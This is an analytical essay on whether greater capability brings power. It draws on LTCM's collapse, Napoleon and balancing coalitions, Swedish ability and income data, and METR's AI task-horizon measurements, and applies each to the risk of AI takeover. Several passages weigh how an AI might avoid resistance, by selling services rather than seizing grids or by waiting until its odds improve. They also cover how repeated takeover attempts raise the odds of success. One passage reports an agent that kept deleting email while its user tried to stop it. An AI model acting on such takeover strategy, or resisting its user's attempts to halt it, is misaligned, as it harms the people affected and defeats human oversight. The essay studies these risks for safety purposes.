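People with larger aims can also lose more when they fail. This happened in 1998 to Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and the wealthy). John Meriwether, a former vice chairman of the investment bank Salomon Brothers, founded it in 1994 with a team that included two Nobel laureates. Fleming and Liu report in *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management* that the fund returned 20% in 1994, 43% in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997.

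LTCM looked for similar securities whose prices had drifted apart and bet that the gap would close. Each bet earned little per dollar, so the fund borrowed heavily to make its bets larger. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999) reports that the fund held over $125 billion in assets at the end of August 1998, more than 25 times the $4.8 billion of capital it had at the start of the year. Most of the hedge funds that reported to regulators held assets worth less than twice their capital. At a ratio of 25 to 1, a 1% rise in the value of the assets increases the capital by 25%, and a 4% fall eliminates it.

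On 17 August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on its debt. Investors around the world rushed to buy whatever was safest and easiest to sell, and the price gaps that LTCM had expected to narrow widened almost everywhere at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, which was about 1.4% of its assets but 44% of the capital it had left. A fund with a 2 to 1 ratio of assets to capital would have lost about 3% of its capital if its assets had fallen by 1.4%.

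LTCM's positions were too large to sell quickly without further losses. On 23 September fourteen banks and brokerage firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund. The US General Accounting Office, in *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), put the fund's losses for 1998 at more than 90% of its capital. A dollar invested at the start would have grown to about $2.83 by the end of 1997, after four profitable years, and then shrunk to less than 30 cents.

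Intelligence contributed to the collapse in two ways. First, very clever people misjudged the risk. LTCM's mathematical models, based on calmer years, underestimated how far prices could move and how likely they were to move together in different countries. The fund maintained that its risk was similar to that of buying ordinary American shares without borrowing. Second, the fund's reputation for brilliance made the mistake more expensive, because a mediocre fund would have struggled to borrow enough to fail on this scale. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that lenders and investors accepted knowing very little about LTCM's risks, partly because of its managers' stature and record.

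But LTCM's rivals made similar errors about risk, and many of them lost money that summer too. The fund differed from them in how much it had staked on being right. Its bets may not have been bad, because by the end of 1999 it had sold most of its positions and paid back the $3.6 billion. It resembled the gambler with a small edge and only £10, who usually goes broke before the edge can pay off. LTCM is also famous because it failed. Its collapse shows how capability can lead to a larger loss, but we can't infer from one case whether very able investors lose more on average than others.

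### Coalitions against a would-be ruler

LTCM fell without anyone trying to bring it down, but very ambitious agents often face deliberate resistance too. A shopkeeper can seek a second shop and alarm hardly anyone, but a ruler who wants a continent alarms every other ruler on it. Scholars of international relations call it balancing when states ally against one that threatens to dominate them. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) explains that, according to the standard theory, no state comes to dominate a group of states, because the prospect leads the others to combine against it. If the theory is right, a bid for dominance is difficult partly because it provokes opposition.

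Napoleon is the obvious example. Revolutionary France and then Napoleon fought much of Europe between 1792 and 1815, and Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, counts five coalitions that Britain led against them. Napoleon was extremely good at defeating coalitions, and by number of battles won he was one of the most successful generals in history. He beat Austria at Marengo in 1800, Austria and Russia at Austerlitz in 1805, Prussia at Jena in 1806, Russia at Friedland in 1807 and Austria again at Wagram in 1809. But he lost most of his army when he invaded Russia in 1812, a final coalition defeated him, and he died in exile.

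Scholars disagree about how much of this was balancing. The political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo, who draw on the historian Paul Schroeder, argue that European states mostly failed to balance from 1798 until after the disaster in Russia. Many kept out of the way or "bandwagoned" by joining the stronger side. France rewarded states that stayed out of Britain's coalitions, and every French victory made its threats against states that joined them more believable.

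Whiteneck replies that most of these states fought first and gave in only after crushing defeats. Prussia became a French satellite after its defeat at Jena, and Spain had to choose between joining France and being destroyed. He models the decision as a game, ranking the possible results for a state such as Austria from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). If France threatens to punish anyone who joins a coalition and Britain does little, Austria gets 2 by staying out and 1 by joining. If Britain instead commits money, ships and troops, Austria gets 1 by staying out and 4 by joining. The rankings are Whiteneck's judgements rather than measurements, but they show that the coalitions needed a rich leader beyond the reach of Napoleon's army.

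On either account, opposition did not guarantee safety. Napoleon's enemies could lose for well over a decade and still recover because he never conquered Britain or Russia. An opponent that could disable all its enemies at once would not give them time to learn from their defeats.

Balancing is also less regular than the standard theory suggests. *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (Levy and Thompson, 2007) reports that great powers consistently balanced against land powers that came close to dominating Europe, but not against weaker leading land powers. Sea powers have faced much less resistance. *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson, 2010), which covers five centuries, finds that coalitions against the leader were fewer and smaller when power in the global system was more concentrated, and that states allied with the leading sea power more often than against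 it. Levy and Thompson suggest this is because sea powers care more about access to markets than about taking territory from other great powers.

Balance-of-power theory fits history less well outside Europe. Kaufman and colleagues collected eight studies of older or non-European systems, including Assyria, Rome and ancient India, and concluded that the studies contradict much conventional wisdom about the balance of power. In ancient China, the state of Qin eventually conquered all its rivals. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), the political scientist Daniel Nexon described a review of four books on the subject and judged that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory.

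This history suggests that the way an AI system sought power would affect how much resistance it met. If a system seized one country's power stations, other countries would have good reason to unite against it, as they did against Napoleon. A system that sold cheap and useful services everywhere would look more like a trading sea power, and governments might compete for its help. The analogy is loose, since states had centuries of practice at judging one another's intentions and have had very little with AI. But it gives no reason to expect resistance to grow with every increase in an AI system's power.

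### An illustration with numbers

A simple model makes it easier to see what the proverb requires. It is only an illustration, and the formulas are chosen for convenience. An agent with capability c picks an aim of difficulty d. Then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(d − c))

gain from success = e^(d/2)

where e is about 2.718. If the difficulty of the aim equals the agent's capability, the agent succeeds half the time. Another unit of capability multiplies the odds of success at a given aim by about 2.7, and another unit of difficulty makes the prize about 65% larger.

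Suppose first that failure costs nothing. The agent's average result is then

expected gain = e^(d/2) / (1 + e^(d − c))

which is largest when d = c. Below that point, making the aim slightly harder adds more to the prize than it takes away from the chance of winning, and above it the reverse is true. An agent that chooses well therefore succeeds half the time, whatever its capability.

An agent with a capability of 2 wins a prize of about 2.7 on half its attempts, while an agent with a capability of 8 wins a prize of about 55 on half its attempts. Their success rates don't show the difference in capability because the agents are attempting different goals. If both attempted a goal of difficulty 4, the weaker agent would succeed about 12% of the time and the stronger one about 98%.

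Now suppose that a failure costs as much as a success would have gained. If p is the chance of success, then

expected gain = e^(d/2) × (2p − 1)

The agent should now be more careful. It does best by aiming about 1.44 units below its capability, where it succeeds about 81% of the time. The success rate is again the same for every agent that chooses its aim well, and the expected gain again grows with capability.

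But an agent that overestimates its capability picks an aim that is too hard by the same amount. If it overestimates by 1.44 units, it thinks it has an 81% chance of success when it really has 50%, and on average it gains nothing. With a larger overestimate, it loses on average. The last column of the table gives the results for agents that overestimate by 2 units and therefore succeed only about 36% of the time.

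| Capability | Expected gain, failure free | Expected gain, failure costly | Expected gain, failure costly and agent overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 2.2 | −2.6 |
| 6 | 10.0 | 6.0 | −7.2 |
| 8 | 27.3 | 16.4 | −19.6 |

The overconfident agents, a group that would include LTCM, behave as the proverb predicts. They all fail equally often, but the more capable ones fail at larger things and lose more.

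A well-calibrated agent does not have this problem, for a reason that doesn't depend on these particular formulas. Other things equal, a more capable agent can always choose the aim that a less capable one would have chosen, and succeed at it at least as often. If it judges its chances correctly and still picks a larger aim, it does so because it expects to achieve more on average, even though it may fail more often.

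Opposition can weaken this advantage. Suppose opponents respond to ambition so strongly that an aim of difficulty d becomes as hard as one of difficulty 2d would otherwise be. If failure carries no penalty, the agent's best choice is then a more modest aim, at which it succeeds 75% of the time. Raising its capability from 4 to 8 still multiplies its expected gain by about 2.7, compared with about 7.4 without the opposition. Greater capability would become a handicap only if opponents reacted to the agent's strength itself, for example by attacking a rising state that had not yet threatened anyone.

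Success rate is a poor measure of power because capable agents that fail often may be weak or may be attempting very difficult things. We can tell which only by comparing agents that pursue the same aims. The proverb casts doubt on the link between capability and power only if agents misjudge their chances or opposition rises steeply with ambition.

Researchers can test how well AI systems judge their chances and, separately, whether capable models fail because they act incoherently. But good calibration on ordinary tasks might not carry over to a takeover. An agent that writes thousands of programs learns how often they fail, but it gets no such practice at taking over the world. It would have to estimate its chances from quite different experience, much as LTCM estimated its risks from calmer years. This is the best reason to think that a superintelligence might badly overreach. However,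 juggins suggests that a system might become reluctant to act if it knew its own mistakes could destroy it, and a cautious system could wait until its odds improved.

### Repeated attempts and other people's losses

A low success rate offers little protection if one success is enough. Suppose that each attempt at takeover has a 5% chance of succeeding, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

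1 − 0.95ⁿ

after n attempts, which comes to 64% after 20 attempts and 92% after 50. The attempts could come from different systems, or from many copies of one system trying different plans at the same time.

Real attempts would not be independent, however, because a failed attempt would warn people, who might then shut systems down or tighten security. If the first attempt had a 5% chance of success and each failure halved the chance for the next, the chance of any attempt ever succeeding would be less than 10%. The risk therefore depends heavily on whether people notice failures and respond well. They would have little opportunity to respond to simultaneous attempts, or to failures that looked like ordinary faults.

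Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), doubts that people would respond well. He argues that researchers spend too little effort on disasters in which neither the AI nor the human response is very competent. In one of his examples, a programming error at OpenAI reversed the reward signal during a model's training. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the error trained the model to produce as much of it as possible. The team was asleep and noticed only after the training run had finished. In another, a director of alignment at Meta connected an AI agent to her email, and it began deleting messages despite her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer to halt it. These examples suggest that even people who work on AI for a living sometimes supervise it carelessly. They are weaker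 evidence about how a takeover attempt would go, because they were small accidents involving systems with no grand aims.

A failed attempt can also be catastrophic for other people. Napoleon eventually lost, but only after wars that killed millions. LTCM estimated that its default could have cost its 17 largest trading partners $3 billion to $5 billion in total. An AI system that tried to seize a country's power grid and failed might still leave hospitals without electricity for weeks.

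The model above can represent this if we assume that failure harms bystanders but not the agent. The agent then chooses aims at which it fails half the time. If each failure harms bystanders as much as success would have benefited the agent, the expected harm is about 1.4 when the agent's capability is 2 and about 27 when it is 8, even though the agent is perfectly calibrated. A more capable system could therefore be more dangerous to other people without being any more likely to succeed.

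The proverb also applies to the people who build AI. Making a superintelligence that reliably does what its makers want is extremely ambitious, and nobody has done it before. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) contrasts this with ordinary science, in which researchers can usually fail as many times as they need to. He fears that failure on the first critical attempt could leave nobody to try again. If so, the fact that very intelligent agents make mistakes is no comfort, because the builders would be working at the edge of their own ability, and everyone else would suffer if they had overrated themselves.

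## Whether measured ability predicts success among people

Psychologists have known for decades that people who score higher on cognitive tests do better on average at school and at work. It is less clear whether this holds among the most powerful people, which is the case that matters for takeover.

Some of the best evidence comes from Sweden. For decades its armed forces tested nearly every young man at about 18, before university or a career could affect the result. Researchers can match the scores to official records of the men's later incomes and political offices. These are only rough measures of power, but governments record them for everyone.

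### Politicians and chief executives

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) combined these scores with records of everyone who ran for Sweden's parliament or a municipal council between 1982 and 2010. The cognitive test covers problem-solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical ability, and is scored from 1 to 9. The average score is 5.1, and the standard deviation, which measures spread, is 1.9. On a bell curve, about 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above the average.

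In the elections from 1991 to 2010, men who stood for a council and lost scored 5.6 on average. Elected councillors averaged 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. The typical member of parliament scored about 0.84 standard deviations above the average man, or higher than roughly 80% of men.

Family background explains only part of elected politicians' higher scores. They also outscored their own siblings, by a gap 70% as large as the one between them and the population. But even among politicians, ability doesn't match power exactly. Mayors score slightly lower than ordinary members of parliament, although people commonly regard mayors as more influential, and Swedish municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP.

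Psychologists also interviewed the men who scored at least 5 on the cognitive test and rated them on qualities such as perseverance, initiative and emotional stability. Dal Bó and colleagues call the result a leadership score. Their figures for 2011 compare politicians with people in other elite occupations.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
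| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

Doctors have the highest cognitive scores, but the heads of large companies have the highest leadership scores and earn three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman use the cognitive scores to argue that reasoning ability matters less in jobs that need long-term strategy. The figures are consistent with that, but they show who gets each job, not who does it well. Medical schools choose students largely by their grades, while voters and company boards look for other things. Perhaps a cleverer mayor would do the job much better and voters can't tell.

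*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same military tests to study 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) scored higher than 83% of men on the cognitive test and 92% in the interview, and was taller than 74%. For Swedish chief executives, at least, cognitive ability was a better predictor than height, and each extra centimetre was about as predictive as 0.9 IQ points. This runs against Patel's suspicion that extreme power correlates even less with skill at abstract ideas than with height.

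Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. The median head of a large company ranked above 95% of men on this combined measure, and his pay was higher than that of 99.9%. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of traits than he did, and about 18,000 of them worked in management. There were more than 100 of these managers for every man who ran a large company.

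Adams and colleagues doubt that a lack of interest in the top job explains much, because so many of these managers had chosen careers that lead towards it, and thousands were running smaller companies. They suggest experience, connections and luck as other explanations, but didn't measure them. Founders are an exception to the general pattern. Many had built successful businesses from nothing, yet they scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower on the three traits than chief executives of companies without a controlling family.

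### Income at the very top

Researchers disagree about whether ability keeps rising with income among the highest earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found a strong overall relationship between wages and cognitive scores among about 59,000 Swedish men, but scores levelled off above about €60,000 a year, at an average of one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in income.

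Keuschnigg and colleagues studied a small part of the workforce. According to their paper's description of its data, quoted in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023), 670,203 men entered the labour market in the relevant years. The researchers kept the 59,387 who were born in Sweden, had taken the compulsory test and could be followed through 11 years of work around the age of 40. The top 1% was therefore only about 590 men.

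Finland and Norway show a different pattern. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö examined more than 350,000 men in each country, and Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reproduces their summary. Men in the top 1% of earnings scored about one standard deviation higher on ability tests than men in the middle, and average scores rose most steeply near the top of the earnings distribution. Almost no top earners had the lowest scores.

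*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an earlier note on the Finnish data, found that men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile on the cognitive test. Men at the 90th percentile of earnings were at about the 68th, and those in the top 1% were at the 80th. Statistics Finland had replaced each wage in the top 1% with the median for that group, which could hide a rise in ability at the very top but is unlikely to create one.

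Terviö could not explain why Sweden looked different, since the Swedish and Finnish graphs are almost identical for the bottom 90% of earners. He suggested that business owners might take some of their income as profits instead of wages, or that future top earners in Sweden might have made less effort on the test. The Finnish and Norwegian samples are much larger and show the same pattern as each other, so a plateau is probably not a general rule. But in the Marginal Revolution post, the economist Tyler Cowen overstates what they show. He cites them alongside his own claim that top performers in almost any field are extremely smart, but an average at the 80th percentile is well above normal, not extreme.

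Wages also leave out much of the income of the richest people. In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) compared Swedish men's cognitive ability scores with their wages and their capital income (interest, dividends and gains from selling assets). Cognitive ability was nearly three times as strongly related to capital income as to labour income. The gap remained large after they allowed for education, occupation, savings and inheritance, and men with higher scores also earned better returns on their wealth. This matters for the argument about position because an able agent can use money to improve its position, and studies of wages understate how much money ability brings.

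High pay can also come from working in the right industry. Wages in finance have risen sharply in recent decades, but Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must* found no evidence that talent in the Swedish financial sector had improved, either on average or at the top.

### Why the most powerful people are rarely the cleverest

Even if ability helps everyone who has it, the most successful people will usually not be the most able. This follows from the arithmetic of any imperfect correlation. A correlation of 1 means that two things rise together perfectly and a correlation of 0 means that knowing one tells us nothing about the other. If we measure ability and success in standard deviations above the average, and the relationship between them is a straight line, then

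expected success = correlation × ability

expected ability = correlation × success

Suppose the correlation between ability and success is 0.3. We should then expect someone 4 standard deviations above average in ability, about one person in 30,000, to be only 1.2 standard deviations above average in success, and someone 5 standard deviations above average in success, about one person in 3.5 million, to be only 1.5 above average in ability. Extreme success comes mostly from factors other than ability, and there are so many people of moderate ability that some of them will be exceptionally high in those other factors.

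This simple rule fits the Swedish chief executives well. A man who earns more than 99.9% of other men is about 3.1 standard deviations above average in pay. With a correlation of 0.3, he should be about 0.93 standard deviations above average in ability, which is higher than 82% of men. Adams and colleagues found 83%. The match is partly luck, since 0.3 is a round number and the Finnish and Norwegian figures fit a correlation nearer 0.4. But it shows that we don't need a special theory to explain why most chief executives aren't geniuses.

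It also shows how little we can conclude from the absence of geniuses among the world's most powerful people. If ability and success both follow bell curves, someone 5 standard deviations above average in success has about a 0.4% chance of being at least 4 above average in ability, which is about 140 times the chance for a random person. So a list of the most powerful people could contain almost no geniuses even if being a genius greatly improved a person's odds of getting onto it.

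Under this rule, average ability keeps rising with success, however slowly, so a plateau like the one in the Swedish wage data needs further explanation. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes one from Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu. In their model, simulated agents try repeatedly to succeed at something, and each success makes the next one more likely. When this effect is strong, the agents with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with slightly fewer. This happens because moderately skilled agents are more common than very skilled ones, and an early success can carry some of them to the top. Early luck helps very skilled agents little because they would probably do well anyway.

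### Comparing people who have already been selected

Comparing only people who have already passed some test of ability makes ability look less useful than it is. Imagine 100 people who want to join a political party. Half are clever, half are well connected, and the two qualities are unrelated, so 25 people have both and 25 have neither. The party accepts anyone with at least one of these qualities. Promotion then depends on whether a member has one or both.

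Among all 100 applicants, the clever ones have 1.5 of these advantages on average and the others have 0.5, a difference of 1. Among party members, the clever ones still average 1.5, but everyone else has connections, so the others average 1 and the difference falls to 0.5. A journalist who knew only party members would think that cleverness mattered half as much as it does. Adams and colleagues likewise compare only men who had already become chief executives when they report that the three traits explain only 9% of the differences in pay.

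Psychologists who study hiring try to correct for this, and they disagree about how. For many years the standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues revised it down to 0.31, arguing that earlier researchers had corrected too much. A standard correction is

corrected correlation = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among employees and U is how many times more widely the test scores of applicants vary than those of employees. Suppose r is 0.25. If applicants vary twice as widely, the corrected figure is 0.46. If employees vary 90% as much as applicants, it is only 0.28. The choice of U can therefore matter more than the data on performance.

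Most of the studies had tested existing employees, who had often been hired without such a test. Sackett's group argued that their scores would vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so a large correction was unjustified. In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth replied that employers had already selected these workers in other ways, and that leaving their results uncorrected would underestimate the value of ability. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran also defended the earlier approach. Sackett's group later looked only at studies from this century and estimated the correlation at 0.22.

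The criticism of large corrections is persuasive, but an employer who never used a test may still have turned away weak candidates after an interview. The true correlation is probably between 0.2 and 0.5. Many of these studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which also reflect whether the supervisor likes the employee. None of the estimates is close to zero, but they are all too low for an employer to predict with confidence how a particular person will do.

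### The top 1%

If extra ability stopped helping above some threshold, people in the top 1% would do equally well however far above the threshold they were. Researchers could check this with the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971. They gave the SAT, a university entrance exam, to children of 12 or 13 who had done well on ordinary school tests. Those children would all have scored near the maximum on a test for their age, but the harder exam revealed differences in their ability. The researchers then followed them for decades.

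Within the top 1%, participants in the top quarter later earned more doctorates and patents, and published more scientific work, than those in the bottom quarter. Harrison Kell, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow followed 320 participants who had scored in about the top one in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. By age 38, 44% of them had doctorates, compared with perhaps 2% of Americans.

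Terviö cites a similar result for inventors from Philippe Aghion and colleagues, who found in the Finnish data that about 7% of men with the highest score on a test of visual and spatial reasoning had filed patents, compared with less than 1% of men below the median.

This is good evidence against a threshold, at least for science and invention. It is weaker evidence about power, because a minister needs the support of people who may dislike clever plans or the person who proposes them, whereas a patent examiner judges only the invention. Children in the American study also learned their scores, and many went on to special courses, so some of their later success may have come from the opportunities that a high score opened up. Such opportunities are a normal part of how ability leads to position, but an AI system might get more of them than a gifted child, or far fewer.

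### Ability and ambition

In *On the Value of Aiming High* (2012), Timothy Judge and John Kammeyer-Mueller studied ambition, which they define as a lasting drive for success and accomplishment. They used records of 717 people from a study that the psychologist Lewis Terman began in California in the 1920s, which followed children with very high IQ scores through their lives. Ambition in this sense is a trait of the person rather than a feature of a goal, but more ambitious people presumably choose larger goals.

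More ambitious participants tended to be more conscientious and outgoing, less anxious, and somewhat more intelligent, and their parents tended to have more prestigious jobs. Ambition predicted more education, a more prestigious occupation and a higher income. It was more than a by-product of ability, and it helped to explain who got ahead among people who were all very able.

Everyone in the sample had a high IQ, so the study probably understates how closely ability and ambition are related in the population. It also doesn't show how often ambitious people reach their goals. A man who wanted to be prime minister and became a mayor appears in records of this kind as a success. To test whether able people aim higher and fail more often, researchers would have to ask people about their goals in advance and then record the failures too. The Swedish registers come closer to this than most records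 because they include candidates who lost, but they list only people who got onto a party's ballot.

### Whole countries

The economist Garett Jones, whom Patel cited for the contrast between individuals and nations, argues in *Hive Mind* that a country's average IQ score matters far more than any one person's. An extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages within a country, while an extra point in a country's average goes with an income difference about six times as large. Jones attributes this gap to the ways clever people benefit others. They save more, which gives other workers better equipment, and they may cooperate more readily and vote for better policies.

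The national figures are very poor evidence for this. Many come from collections by the psychologist Richard Lynn, who often used small and unrepresentative samples. The anthropologist Rebecca Sear found that the figure for Angola came from 19 people in a study of malaria. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa and found an average of about 80, while Lynn had put it below 70. They also questioned whether the tests measured the same thing there as in the countries where psychologists designed them. Wealth may also raise scores, since rich countries can afford better food and schools. International school tests rank countries in a broadly similar order, which supports Jones, but those results depend even more directly on schooling.

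Experiments are a better guide to whether the spillovers exist. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos had people repeatedly play a game in which each player gains by cheating once but both do better over time if they cooperate. They put people with higher test scores in one group and people with lower scores in another. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation then rose in the higher-scoring group and fell in the other, so the higher-scoring players earned more. This supports part of Jones's explanation without relying on national averages, though a game with small payments is weak evidence about why some countries are rich.

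### How much carries over to AI

A correlation depends on how much ability varies as well as on how much it helps. Suppose each extra standard deviation of ability adds 0.3 to success, and everything else, such as luck and family, has a spread of about 0.95. Then

correlation = 0.3 × s / √((0.3 × s)² + 0.95²)

where s is the spread of ability. Among people s is 1, and the correlation is 0.3. In a population whose abilities varied ten times as widely, the correlation would be 0.95, even though each unit of ability helped exactly as much as before. The small correlations in human data are therefore compatible with a very large effect of a very large gap. If Yudkowsky is right that human minds differ very little, that would explain why luck and background seem so important among people.

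But the formula assumes that the straight line continues. Apart from the disputed Swedish plateau, the human data give no firm evidence that it bends within the range of human ability, and they can't show what happens beyond that range. They don't even provide a unit for measuring how far above people a superintelligence would be.

Much of human success is relative. Sweden has 290 municipalities, each with one mayor, so if every Swede became cleverer overnight there would still be 290 mayors. The 18,000 Swedish managers with better traits than the typical head of a large company also compete with one another for a few posts. A manager who wins one can't fill the others, but copies of an AI system could.

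An AI system would also start from a different position than a Swedish conscript. It lacks a conscript's vote, property rights and family, but it might have a wealthy owner and access to millions of customers from its first day. The qualities that psychologists assessed in the interview predicted who would run a company nearly twice as strongly as the cognitive test did, and developers may find some of them, such as persistence and calm under stress, easier to build into software than to teach to a person. Because the records cover careers in which success required somebody's vote, money or approval, they don't show how much ability would help an agent that was prepared to steal what it needed.

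## Whether more capable AI systems succeed at larger tasks

Researchers can compare AI systems that pursue the same goals, which is rarely possible with people. They can give many models the same tasks, let each model try several times, and count the successes.

### Measuring the length of a task

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known figures of this kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

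chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and T is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR also reports the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the agent works on it, and agents usually finish faster than people. The steps of a long task also have to depend on one another, so METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent's success rate can vary widely among tasks close in length to its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

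When METR introduced the measure, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) gives horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with results on a revised set of tasks, some of them much longer. Summarising the update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) writes that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in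 a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older pace.

The trend is more trustworthy than the individual figures. In January 2026, METR (2026) had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but had timed people on only five of them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available, which made it difficult to estimate an upper limit on its ability, so the 12-hour figure had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The human times in the new set are again mostly estimates.

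*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous analysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possibility that remains untested.

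A tenfold increase in task length is also harder for a model at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the early progress on METR's chart was easy, and the later progress is more impressive than it looks there.

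### Ord's half-life and what replaced it

How does an agent fare on a task well beyond its horizon? The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays like a radioactive element:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/T)

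An agent with a 10-hour horizon completes a 40-hour task 0.5⁴ of the time, or about 6%. If its horizon doubles to 20 hours, it completes the task 25% of the time, four times as often. On an 80-hour task, the same improvement raises success from 0.4% to 6%, a factor of 16. Under this model, a given gain in capability raises the success rate by a larger factor on longer tasks.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with one more parameter, k:

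chance of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the risk of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what those values imply.

| | 1-hour task, horizon 10 hours | 40-hour task, horizon 10 hours | 40-hour task, horizon 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
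| Constant rate (k = 1) | 93% | 6% | 25% |
| Typical AI agent (k = 0.6) | 84% | 20% | 35% |
| Typical person (k = 0.37) | 74% | 31% | 41% |

Agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought, and worse on short ones. A person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would still do better on very long tasks. Newer models have improved mostly by failing less often at every stage of a task, with little change in k.

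The risk of failure may fall over time because some tasks suit an agent better than others, rather than because the agent becomes more reliable as it works. Even if the risk within each task is constant, attempts at unsuitable tasks tend to fail early, so the attempts still running after several hours are mostly at tasks that suit the agent. GPT-5's results fit this explanation, since it always passed many of the tasks and never passed many others.

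The task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is much harder to estimate than the 50% length. If the 50% length is 10 hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99% length of about nine minutes, while Hamilton's curve with k at 0.6 implies about half a minute. METR's curve gives a 99% length about 20 times longer than Hamilton's does, and both curves fit the data about equally well, so nobody knows the true figure. The 99% length matters far more than the 50% length for a plan in which a single mistake would expose the agent.

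### From benchmarks to real jobs

METR's older tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, unlike most jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

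These figures are also evidence against a constant failure rate. If the longer tasks take twice as long on average, a constant rate and 46% success on the shorter ones would give 0.46², or 21%, success on the longer ones, not 35%. More importantly, the figures show newer systems succeeding at larger tasks in ordinary work as well as on tests. But the agents failed most of the jobs that take two to four hours, so they are still far from completing jobs that take a working week.

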